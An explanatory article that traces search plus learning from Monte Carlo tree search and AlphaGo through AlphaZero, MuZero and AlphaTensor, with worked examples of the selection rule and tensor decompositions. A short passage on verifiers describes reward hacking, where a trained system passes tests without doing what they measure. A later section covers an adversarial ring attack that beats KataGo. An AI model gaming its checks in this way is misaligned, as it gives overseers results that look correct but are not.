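# Search combined with learning at scale: from AlphaGo through AlphaTensor and AlphaCode to language-model agents

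## What search and learning each contribute

A program that has to choose among many options can search, rely on what it has learned, or do both. Search means using computation to try out several possible actions or answers before choosing one, as a chess program does when it plays through thousands of continuations before moving. Learning means adjusting a program from data so that it can make a good guess without trying everything out. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, combined the two at large scale. DeepMind and others have since applied the combination to matrix multiplication, formal proof and programming, and many people see today's AI agents, which write software or do research over many steps, as descendants of this work.

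How far later systems for programming, mathematics and agent tasks descend from the game-playing systems depends on which parts of the method carried over. Some parts may have carried over and others not, because a game has exact rules and an undisputed winner, and most other work does not.

### One small game

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show the vocabulary. Take this position, with X to move:

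```
X X .
O O .
X O .
```

The arrangement of marks is the *state*. X has three possible *actions*, one for each empty square in the right-hand column. The *reward* comes only when the game ends, and is +1 if X wins, −1 if O wins, and 0 for a draw. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, uses the same terms for chess and Go, where the state is the board position and an action is a move.

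A *policy* gives each available action a probability. A beginner's policy might put a third on each square, while a good player's puts everything on the top one, which completes a row. A *value function* estimates how well things will end from any given state. This position needs no estimate, because we can work backwards from the finished games. The top square wins at once, so it is worth +1. The middle square blocks O's row, but O then has to block X's, and the game is drawn, so it is worth 0. The bottom square lets O complete the middle row and win, so it is worth −1. This method, called minimax, assumes at each step that the player to move picks their best option.

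A computer can do the same from the empty board, since there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill nine squares. Checkers, with about 10¹⁸ positions, is near the limit of what exhaustive search can handle. According to Plaat, a research team needed months of computer time to go through all the relevant lines and prove that perfect play by both sides gives a draw. Go is far beyond that limit. It has about 250 legal moves per turn over about 150 turns, or roughly 250¹⁵⁰ (10³⁶⁰) sequences of moves, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo. Even a computer a million times faster would search only two or three moves further ahead.

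Silver and colleagues use two methods to shrink such a tree. A value function reduces the depth, because the program stops after some number of moves and uses the function's estimate in place of everything below. A policy reduces the breadth, because the program looks mainly at moves to which the policy gives a fair probability. Both methods give up certainty, since the estimate can be wrong and a neglected move can be important.

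For chess, people could write a usable value function by hand. It counted the pieces and added something for mobility and control of the centre, while a deep search handled the tactics. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. Nobody found a hand-written value function for Go that was both fast and good. Stones do not move once placed, captures are rarer among strong players, and a stone's effect may show only long after any feasible search has stopped.

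### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 the computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which doesn't need a hand-written evaluation. It builds a tree of continuations from the current position, adding a small piece on each pass, and favors continuations that look promising or have been little explored.

In each pass, the program first *selects* a path down the tree it has built so far, preferring moves that have done well but giving a bonus to moves it has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, it *expands* the tree by adding a new position. It then *evaluates* that position. Early versions did this by playing random moves to the end of the game and noting who won, but a learned value function can supply the estimate instead. Last, the program *backs up* the result by raising the visit count and updating the average result at every position on the path to the root.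 A typical search makes 1,000 to 10,000 passes, by Plaat's figures. The program then plays the move it has visited most rather than the one with the best average, because a high average may rest on a few lucky passes, whereas the search keeps returning to a move only if it keeps doing well.

The position above shows what the tree adds to the random games. If both sides fill the remaining squares at random, the top square averages +1, the middle one +½ and the bottom one −½. The ranking is right, but the last two averages are too high because a random O misses the correct reply half the time. Once O's replies are in the tree, the select step sends more and more passes to O's best reply, and the averages fall towards the true values of 0 and −1. Plaat cites a proof by Kocsis and Szepesvári, also from 2006, that with a suitable selection rule the values converge to the minimax values, given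 enough passes.

Monte Carlo tree search took Go programs from around 10 kyu, a middling amateur grade, to 2 or 3 dan, a strong amateur one, within a few years. Progress then stalled at 4 or 5 dan on the full board, despite many refinements. These programs did use some learning, mostly of small patterns of stones from expert games, so their record is not quite a test of search by itself. But it is a fair indication of how far search gets when the guesses that guide it are crude.

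### Learning from examples, from reward and from self-play

Supervised learning uses examples that come with the right answer. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights to make the right answer more probable. For a Go policy, the examples are positions from strong players' games, and the right answer is the move the player made. Training is fast and stable because every example yields a correction. But the network learns to imitate, so training treats an expert's blunder as the right answer and a winning move that no expert would play as a mistake.

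In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely, without anyone supplying the right move. One complete attempt, from the start to the reward, is a *rollout*. In the simplest scheme, winning a game raises the probability of every move the winner made, including the poor ones. This works only because poor moves appear more often in lost games, so the errors in credit average out over very many rollouts. A value function makes the signal less noisy by estimating the expected result from a given position, which training can compare with the actual result. Because RL needs so many rollouts, large systems split the work between *actors*, the machines that produce rollouts, and *learners*, the machines that use them to update the network. RL also needs the system to try a variety of actions, because an action it never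 tries can't earn a reward.

Self-play, in which a system plays against itself to produce training data, is more a source of data than an alternative to search or learning. The supply is endless, and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Backgammon provided an early demonstration. Gerald Tesauro's program Neurogammon learned from positions that an expert had evaluated and reached an intermediate level. His next program, TD-Gammon, learned from games against itself and in 1992 played at the level of the world's best. Plaat notes that TD-Gammon also used hand-crafted heuristics, so self-play does not account for all of its success. Self-play also requires a computer to be able to simulate the whole activity and determine who won, a condition that is easy to overlook because games meet it so easily.

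### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, from a fixed list. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, so the program can sample a hundred and keep the best. In game terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the language model is the policy.

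Developers first train a language model by supervised learning to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and many then train it further with RL. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible strings a thousand tokens long, a far larger space than Go's. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, and a trained model assigns them almost no probability. The model thus reduces the breadth of the search, as the policy does in Go, and it narrows the options so much that sampling a few answers, without a search tree, is often an adequate search.

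A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The model only produces text, and an ordinary program carries out the commands it writes. To fix a bug in some software, for example, the model might first write a command that runs the software's tests. The program executes the command and appends the output, which is the agent's observation, to the text. The model then writes a command to open a file, then an edit, then another run of the tests, until it writes that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps. It is usually more helpful to treat a whole command as the agent's action. The state also becomes harder to define, because it includes every file on the computer and the text shows only some of them.

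### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

In a board game, the rules determine the reward. In most of the cases that follow, the reward comes instead from a *verifier*, a program that checks a result automatically, such as a set of tests for software or a proof checker for mathematics. Training a language model with rewards from a verifier is called RL with verifiable rewards. A verifier checks a finished result, whereas a value function predicts the outcome of that check while the work is still under way.

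Verifiers are useful because many problems are much easier to check than to solve. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, where filling the grid takes many trials but checking a full grid is trivial. Preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests can widen the gap, because checking each further attempt then takes almost no effort. Not every problem has this gap. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less requires adding them again, and Wei points out that a new diet is easy to propose but takes years to evaluate.

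A recent case from mathematics shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. The Jacobian conjecture holds that if a certain determinant of a map made of polynomials is a non-zero constant, then the map has an inverse. In July 2026, work with the AI model Claude Fable led to a counterexample in three variables. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao describes a check that a patient student could do, which is to compute the determinant, −2, and confirm that three particular points all give the same output, so no inverse can exist. Finding the map is much harder because more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to vanish together, and Tao thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*,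 verified the map with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Checks in Lean, another such program, appeared on the day of the announcement.

Wei goes further and proposes a "verifier's law" that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify, and will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Wei counts a task as easy to verify if its answers can be checked objectively, quickly and many at once, and if the check closely tracks their real quality and can rank them by degree. The reasoning about training is sound, because a quick and reliable reward allows many corrections. Wei also observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people proposed, and that these were easy to verify. This historical evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei concedes, a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become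 popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks to compare with.

The hardest failure to notice is verification that does not track real quality. A program can pass every test and still be wrong in a case the tests leave out. Training against such tests rewards whatever passes them, which may lead to *reward hacking*, or scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Go does not have this problem because winning the game is the whole aim.

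### Where the search sits

Nearly all the systems in the later sections combine a policy, some form of search and a check on the result. They differ mainly in where the search takes place: during training, at test time around a fixed network, or inside one long chain of written reasoning. A system may use more than one.

During training, search can produce better data. A search that starts from a network's guess usually finds a better choice, and developers can train the network to predict that choice, so that the next search starts from a better guess. This is *search as teacher*. An early example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he began in 1949 and which adjusted the coefficients of its evaluation according to the outcome of its own search. The developer supplies the extra compute once, during training, and afterwards getting the improved guess for a new position only requires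 running the network.

Search at test time uses *test-time compute*, meaning computation on a particular problem after training is finished, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Silver and colleagues let one of AlphaGo's policy networks play without search against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move, and the network won 85% of the games. With search, AlphaGo running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against Pachi and several other programs, some of them stronger than Pachi. So the network's learned guesses were already more effective than a large search with poor guidance, and adding search made the program much stronger still. Unless someone trains the network on the search results, this gain does not carry over to the next problem, and the program has to search again from the same network.

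Before it answers, a language model can write out an attempt, run into a contradiction, go back and try another approach, all in one continuous text. AlphaGo has no counterpart to this search within written reasoning. The policy generates the whole text token by token, including each decision to drop one line and start another, without a separate program to keep a tree or count visits. Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition. Here, it counts when the text contains several attempts and a choice among them, so a long calculation that goes straight from start to finish is not search, however many tokens it takes.

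## AlphaGo to MuZero: a search that trains its own network

The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind described in January 2016 used tree search only to choose moves during games. Its networks had already been trained on human games and on self-play without search. Over the next four years, DeepMind began training the network mainly on the results of the search. It also dropped the human games, then the parts specific to Go, and then the search's access to the rules.

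### How AlphaGo learned

Silver and colleagues first trained a 13-layer network to imitate strong players by predicting their moves, using nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games on an online Go server. On positions held back from training, it predicted the move correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. They also trained a much cruder policy that used only small patterns of stones. It was right 24.2% of the time, but it picked a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the large network, so it was fast enough to play games to the end inside the search.

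A copy of the imitation network then trained by self-play, against earlier versions of itself chosen at random so that it didn't learn to beat only one opponent. After each game, the training program adjusted the network's weights to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. It used the *policy gradient* method, which changes each weight in proportion to z times the gradient of log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the move and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a day, or about 1.3 million games, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network.

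The value network was harder to train. When trained on the human games, it memorised their results instead of learning to evaluate positions, because consecutive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues therefore generated more than 30 million self-play games and kept one position from each. After training on these positions, the two errors were almost the same, at 0.226 and 0.234. One run of this value network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the self-play network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

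### Choosing which move to look at next

AlphaGo's search is Monte Carlo tree search with the networks supplying the guesses. When a new position enters the tree, the policy network gives each legal move a probability P, called its *prior*. The value network estimates the result, the crude policy plays the game out once, and the search averages the two. On each pass, the program works its way down the tree by taking the move with the highest score at every position:

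```
score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)
```

Here N is the number of passes through the move and Q is their average result. The total counts the passes through all the moves available in that position, and the constant c sets how much to explore. The second term is the bonus, which is large for a move with a high prior and few passes, and shrinks as the passes add up.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 16 passes through a position with three moves. The square root of 16 is 4, so each move's bonus is 6 × P / (1 + N).

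| Move | N | Q | P | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| B | 4 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| C | 2 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

C has the lowest average so far, but it has the highest score because two visits are few for a move with a prior of 0.3, so the search tries it next. If that pass returns a poor result, say 0.10, C's average falls to 0.30 and its score to 0.76, and the next pass goes to B. If it returns 0.40 again, C keeps the highest score and gets another visit.

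AlphaGo's search worked better when P came from the imitation network than when it came from the self-play network, even though the self-play network was a much stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. They report no experiment that isolates this cause, but the selection rule makes it plausible. If the prior for C were 0.01, its score would be 0.42 and the search would not select it. With the other scores staying near 0.8, it would take about 6,400 passes in total before C got a third visit. A prior that is usually right but gives other moves very little probability can therefore keep the search from discovering the prior's mistakes. This problem doesn't apply to the value network, which only estimates who is winning, and the version built from the stronger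 self-play policy did work better.

Silver and colleagues also removed the components one at a time and rated the results on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. The complete single-machine program rated 2,890, and the imitation network without search rated 1,517. The program's rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, 2,177 without the played-out games, and 2,077 without the policy network. So no single component accounts for the program's strength, and in this first version the crude played-out games contributed more than the value network.

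In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in informal games with less time. The version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 five months later had larger networks, and its value network learned from games that AlphaGo had played using search. DeepMind repeated this process several times, and it turned out to matter more than the larger networks.

### AlphaGo Zero: the search as teacher

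Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in October 2017, extended this to the policy and removed the human games altogether. AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and a value v, and its weights start out random. It uses no played-out games, only the network's value. In every position of every self-play game it runs a search of 1,600 passes, plays a move according to the visit counts, and stores three things: the position, the share of visits each move received (written π), and, once the game is over, who won (z). Training then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

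```
loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + a penalty on large weights
```

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares.

If the search in the example stopped after its 16 passes, the target would be 10/16 = 0.625 for A, 4/16 = 0.25 for B and 2/16 = 0.125 for C. The network's probabilities were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Their cross-entropy with the target is 0.99, and the lowest possible is 0.90, so training raises the probabilities of A and B and lowers that of C. If the network had also put the value of the position at 0.45, the value term would be 0.30 after a win for the player and 2.10 after a loss.

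If the same position came up again after training had moved the priors all the way to the target, the visit counts and averages from the table would give A a score of 0.84, B 0.85 and C 0.65. The next pass would go to B, whereas with the old priors it went to C. In a fresh search, more of the 1,600 passes would go to the moves the previous search found good, so the search would look further ahead along them and might find something the previous one missed. Its visit counts then become the next target. The value improves in a similar way. Because the search picks the moves in self-play, v learns to predict the results of games between players stronger than the network alone, and a better v gives each pass a more accurate estimate to average.

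At first the network's guesses are worthless, so training starts from the scores that the rules assign to finished games. Presumably the network first learns to judge positions near the end of the game, where the result depends least on the random moves still to come, and searches from a few moves earlier can then use those judgements. Silver and colleagues describe the procedure as a form of *policy iteration*, an older method that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and using the estimates to find a better one. With a neural network, no round is guaranteed to help, because the network can only approximate the search. AlphaGo Zero therefore adopted new weights only if they won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the root of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that even a move with a very low prior had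 some chance of being visited.

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber arrived at the same idea independently in 2017 and called it *Expert Iteration*. They called the slow tree search the expert and the fast network its apprentice. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, and the expert then searches with the improved apprentice as its guide. They demonstrated the method in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Silver and colleagues point to earlier work by Guo and others that also trained a network on the output of a search, for Atari video games, but that search stayed fixed and did not use the trained network, so the improvement happened only once.

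AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training, and after 72 hours beat it 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals, using almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero, but it was first trained on human games. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's purely on human moves. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network, 54.3% against 49.0%, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

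Part of the gain over the Lee Sedol version came from better network design rather than from using the search as teacher. Silver and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same self-play data. Replacing the old design with a residual network, a type that had recently done well in image recognition, added over 600 Elo, and merging the policy and value networks added roughly another 600. The final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 Elo above the Lee Sedol version, so network design could account for much of the gap, although gains of this kind don't simply add up.

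### AlphaZero: one method for three games

Go suits this kind of network unusually well. A pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board, every move is a choice of one point, and no game in these experiments ended in a draw. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed the parts of the method that relied on these properties. AlphaZero predicted the expected result, counting a draw as 0, and no longer rotated and reflected positions to get eight times the training data. It also dropped the 400-game test and always used the latest weights. The settings were the same for all three games, except for the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for the size of the weight updates.

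AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion at shogi (Japanese chess). In Go, it won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, even without the extra training data generated from the board's symmetry. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) had reported a main match of only 100 games against Stockfish, at a fixed minute per move, and another 100 games from each of 12 common human openings. The 2018 tests used tournament time limits and added matches against a newer Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, which AlphaZero also won.

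AlphaZero's use of Monte Carlo tree search in chess was a surprise, because for decades the best programs had used alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips lines that provably cannot change the result. The 2017 AlphaZero paper suggests why averaging works better with a neural network, which sometimes makes large errors. Minimax picks the extreme value, so it tends to carry the largest error up to the root, while Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so the errors partly cancel. This is an argument and not a measurement, and it doesn't rule out combining alpha-beta search with a neural network. Stockfish did so in 2020, when it adopted a small neural network for evaluation and kept its alpha-beta search.

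### How much the search contributes

Search still makes the program much stronger after training, even though the network has by then learned a great deal of what the search finds. On the rating scale that Silver and colleagues used for Go, the network trained for 40 days rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with about five seconds of search per move. Taken literally, this 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

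The network's rating of 3,055 without search was close to the 3,144 of the program that beat Fan Hui, which searched across many machines. Training had thus given a single run of the network nearly all of that program's strength. The program with search had also improved by then, because it used the same improved network.

AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish 60 million. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, examining about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. With a thirtieth of the time, it lost to Stockfish, according to the chess news site chess24. These figures show how selective a search can be when it has good guesses to go on, but not that AlphaZero used less computation, because one run of a large network takes far more computation than one Stockfish evaluation, and the two programs ran on different hardware.

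Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training and search more directly in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained many AlphaZero-style agents of different sizes on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and let them play with different amounts of search. With ten times more training compute, an agent needed about one-fifteenth as much test-time compute to play equally well, down to the point where it was making a single pass.

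Whether to use extra compute for training or for search depends on how often the agent will play. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of compute and each game takes 15 units of search. At Jones's rate, raising training to 10,000 units cuts search to 1 unit per game, so the extra 9,000 units are recovered after about 640 games. An agent that will play only a few games uses less compute overall if it relies on search instead. Hex on a small board is a simple test case, though, with exact rules and a level of perfect play that the agents could reach, so the ratio itself may not hold elsewhere.

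### MuZero: searching without the rules

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game. To look three moves ahead, it has to compute exactly which position those moves lead to. That is easy in chess, but most tasks outside board games have no simulator that is both exact and fast.

MuZero, described by Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020), learns a substitute for the game's rules. It has three learned functions. The first turns what the program observes, such as a board or the last few frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board. The search works as before, with the same kind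 of selection rule, except that every position below the root of the tree is a predicted hidden state.

To train these functions, the program takes a stretch of a game it has played. It encodes the first observation, then applies the second function five times, using the actions taken in the game. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted policy with the visit shares from the search, and the predicted value with the result that followed. Training propagates all the errors back through the whole chain. A hidden state has to keep only what helps to predict rewards, values and good moves. The loss doesn't require it to look like the board or to contain enough information to redraw it, so in a video game the model can ignore a moving background that has no effect on the score.

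MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, did slightly better in Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, the learned model still worked in searches far longer than those used in training, and playing strength kept rising. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off early, and the policy did well with hardly any search. This may be because many Atari games depend more on quick reactions than on looking ahead, or because the learned model is less accurate in Atari.

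MuZero learns without the rules only in the sense that it cannot try out moves on an exact copy of the game. It still needs a real game to play in, one that accepts its actions, identifies the legal ones at the current move and returns the reward.

A different obstacle is the number of actions. The selection rule needs a prior and a visit count for every available move, which is manageable for the 362 moves in Go. But a simulated body with 21 joints, each of which can push, pull or rest, has 3²¹ or about ten billion possible actions at every moment, and if the forces vary continuously, the actions can't be listed. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert et al., 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero to deal with this. At each position in the tree, the program draws a small number of actions from the policy, perhaps 20, and searches only among those. Training then moves the policy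 towards the sampled actions that the search visited most, so the next draw comes from a better distribution. An action missing from one sample can still appear in another.

The priors need a correction because a probable action is already more likely to be sampled, and also giving it a high prior would count its probability twice. When the program samples directly from the policy, the correct prior is the share of the draws that an action received, so an action drawn 5 times in 20 gets 0.25. Hubert and colleagues tested the method in Go, where they could compare it with a search over all the moves. With samples of 15 to 100 moves, the results approached those of the full search as the sample grew. The method also learned to control simulated bodies with many joints. It depends on the policy giving good actions a reasonable chance from the start, because the search can't choose an action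 that is never sampled.

### Positions that self-play doesn't reach

Training AlphaZero by self-play in full-size Go took roughly 1.5 million chip-hours, according to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Every game starts from the empty board, so much of this computation goes to positions that the network already handles well. Tsai and colleagues instead start some games from positions that the program has misjudged. They measure the misjudgement, or *regret*, as the squared gap between the search's estimate and the final result, averaged over the rest of the game. Most positions have a regret close to zero, which makes the exact value hard to learn, so they train an extra network output to rank positions by regret instead.

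On small boards of Go, Othello and Hex, the method gained an average of 77 Elo over plain AlphaZero. It also helped a 9×9 Go network that had nearly stopped improving. With 40 more rounds of training, restarts raised the network's win rate against KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs, from 69.3% to 78.2%, while ordinary self-play brought no improvement. The network evidently still made errors that games from the empty board no longer exposed often enough to correct.

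KataGo also has errors of this kind, including a very large one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found it by training an opponent solely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo's network fixed and let the opponent use it during search to predict KataGo's replies. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and the opponent won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was set to play well above human strength.

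The attacker gets KataGo to build a chain of stones in a closed ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo's value estimate counts the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The capture decides the game, so the attacker can win without playing good Go. The same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training of the attacker. People can learn it too, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

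The weakness probably comes from self-play. Both sides share the same value estimate, so if it is wrong about rings, neither side tries to exploit the error and few results correct it. KataGo already began some self-play games from altered positions, as Tsai and colleagues note, but this did not fix the problem. A longer search helps, but each pass relies on the same faulty estimate unless it goes deep enough to reach the capture. The attacker still won most of its games when KataGo made ten million passes per move.

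*Can Go AIs be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developers had added hand-made ring positions to its training. This stopped the original attack, but a newly trained attacker beat the updated network in 91% of games. The second defence alternated between training attackers and training KataGo against them for several rounds, and a new attacker still won 81% of games. The third replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, in case the convolutional design was causing the weakness. An attacker won 78% of games against the transformer.

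Each defence faced an attacker trained specifically against it, which is a much harder test than any ordinary opponent. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular examples of it without learning the general fact that a ring of stones can be captured.

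## AlphaTensor: finding matrix multiplication algorithms as a one-player game

AlphaZero's method needs exact rules and a score, but not an opponent. In October 2022 DeepMind published AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero that plays a one-player game. The rules allow a game to finish only when its moves form a correct algorithm for multiplying matrices, and the score depends on how many multiplications that algorithm uses. A blind spot like KataGo's could still make such a system miss a good algorithm, but not accept a wrong one.

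A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n×n matrices takes n³ multiplications of individual numbers, or 8 for 2×2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with only 7, and researchers have since looked for similar savings at other sizes.

### An algorithm as a sum

The product of two complex numbers shows how such a saving works. (a + bi)(c + di) has the real part ac − bd and the imaginary part ad + bc, so the schoolbook method takes four multiplications. Three are enough:

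```
m1 = c(a + b)
m2 = a(d − c)
m3 = b(c + d)

real part      = m1 − m3 = ac − bd
imaginary part = m1 + m2 = ad + bc
```

This takes five additions and subtractions instead of two, so it only pays when multiplying costs much more than adding.

To search for tricks like this, it helps to write the problem as a table of numbers with three dimensions, called a tensor. It has one entry for each combination of a number from the first factor (a or b), a number from the second (c or d) and an output (the real or the imaginary part). The entry is the coefficient of that product in that output. For complex multiplication, the table has two layers:

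```
         real part      imaginary part
          c    d           c    d
    a     1    0           0    1
    b     0   −1           1    0
```

Each multiplication in an algorithm has its own table, determined by three short lists of coefficients. For m1, u = (1, 1) puts both a and b in the first bracket, v = (1, 0) puts only c in the second, and w = (1, 1) adds the product once to each output. Every entry of m1's table is the product of one number from each list. A table of this form is a *rank-one tensor*. An algorithm is correct exactly when its rank-one tensors add up to the full table, and it uses one multiplication for each term in the sum. The smallest possible number of terms, and so of multiplications, is the *rank* of the full tensor.

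Matrix multiplication works the same way with a bigger table. A 2×2 matrix has four entries, so the table is 4×4×4 and contains eight 1s. The schoolbook method builds this table from eight rank-one tensors, one for each 1, while Strassen's algorithm builds it from seven. For 4×4 matrices the table is 16×16×16. No efficient general method is known for finding the rank of such a table, and even for 3×3 matrices the minimum number of multiplications is an open question. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) report in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* that the best known algorithm uses 23 multiplications and the best proven lower bound is 19.

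Saving one multiplication in eight matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. If we cut two 4×4 matrices into 2×2 blocks, Strassen's formulas multiply them with 7 products of blocks, and each product takes 7 multiplications, so the total is 49 instead of 64. Applying the formulas recursively to N×N matrices reduces the number of multiplications from N³ to about N^2.81. The extra additions matter less as the blocks grow, since adding two large blocks takes far less work than multiplying them.

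### TensorGame

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such sums into a game, TensorGame. The state is a tensor, which starts as the full table for the multiplication in question. A move is a choice of three lists u, v and w, and the program subtracts the resulting rank-one tensor from the state. The game ends when every entry is zero. The subtracted tensors then add up to the original table, so the moves form a correct algorithm that doesn't need to be tested on actual matrices.

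For the complex product, the three moves are m1, m2 and m3, each with its contribution to the outputs:

```
                       real part      imaginary part
                        c    d           c    d
    after m1      a     0    0          −1    1
                  b    −1   −1           0    0

    after m2      a     0    0           0    0
                  b    −1   −1           0    0

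    after m3      a     0    0           0    0
                  b     0    0           0    0
```

The first move is hard to find by looking at the table because there are four non-zero entries both before and after it. A player who always cleared as many entries as possible would start with a schoolbook move such as ac, which leaves three non-zero entries, but would then need three more moves. Looking ahead and having a good value estimate help in positions like this.

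Every move earns a reward of −1, so the three-move game scores −3 and the schoolbook game −4. The program also stops any game that reaches a move limit and subtracts a penalty equal to the sum of the ranks of the remaining tensor's layers, which is never less than the number of moves still needed. If the limit here were one move, m1 would leave two layers of rank one and score −1 − 2 = −3. The schoolbook move would leave one layer of rank one and one of rank two, and score −1 − 3 = −4. In this example, the better move scores higher even when the game is unfinished.

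The game is difficult because each turn has so many possible moves. In the 4×4 game, a move sets 48 coefficients, so if each is 0 or 1, there are 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion. Fawzi and colleagues put the number above 10¹² for most matrix sizes of interest, compared with hundreds in chess or Go.

### What the game needed beyond AlphaZero

AlphaTensor can't list all its possible moves, so it samples them, as Sampled MuZero does. The network generates each move piece by piece, much as a language model generates text, and the search chooses among the sampled moves using a selection formula like AlphaZero's. Because the order of subtractions doesn't matter, many sequences of moves lead to the same tensor. The search merges these into one position instead of exploring each separately.

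A second problem is that an untrained player who picks moves at random will almost never reach the zero tensor. However, it is easy to construct a tensor with a known solution by adding up random rank-one tensors. Fawzi and colleagues made 5 million of these synthetic demonstrations and trained the network to imitate them, while also training it on its own games. They found that this mixture worked much better than either kind of training alone, even though random tensors have different properties from the ones that represent matrix multiplication. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaTensor therefore relied on supervised learning, but its examples contained no algorithms designed by people.

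The third addition was a change of basis. The same multiplication can have different tables in different coordinates. In the complex example, we could describe the first number by a + b and b instead of a and b, and get a different table with the same rank. A solution for any of these tables converts back into an algorithm for the original one. AlphaTensor played in about 100,000 randomly chosen bases as well as the standard one, and it needed to succeed in only one of them. The extra bases added variety to the games. They also partly made up for restricting the coefficients to a fixed list, such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, because a solution that stays within the list in one basis may go outside it in another.

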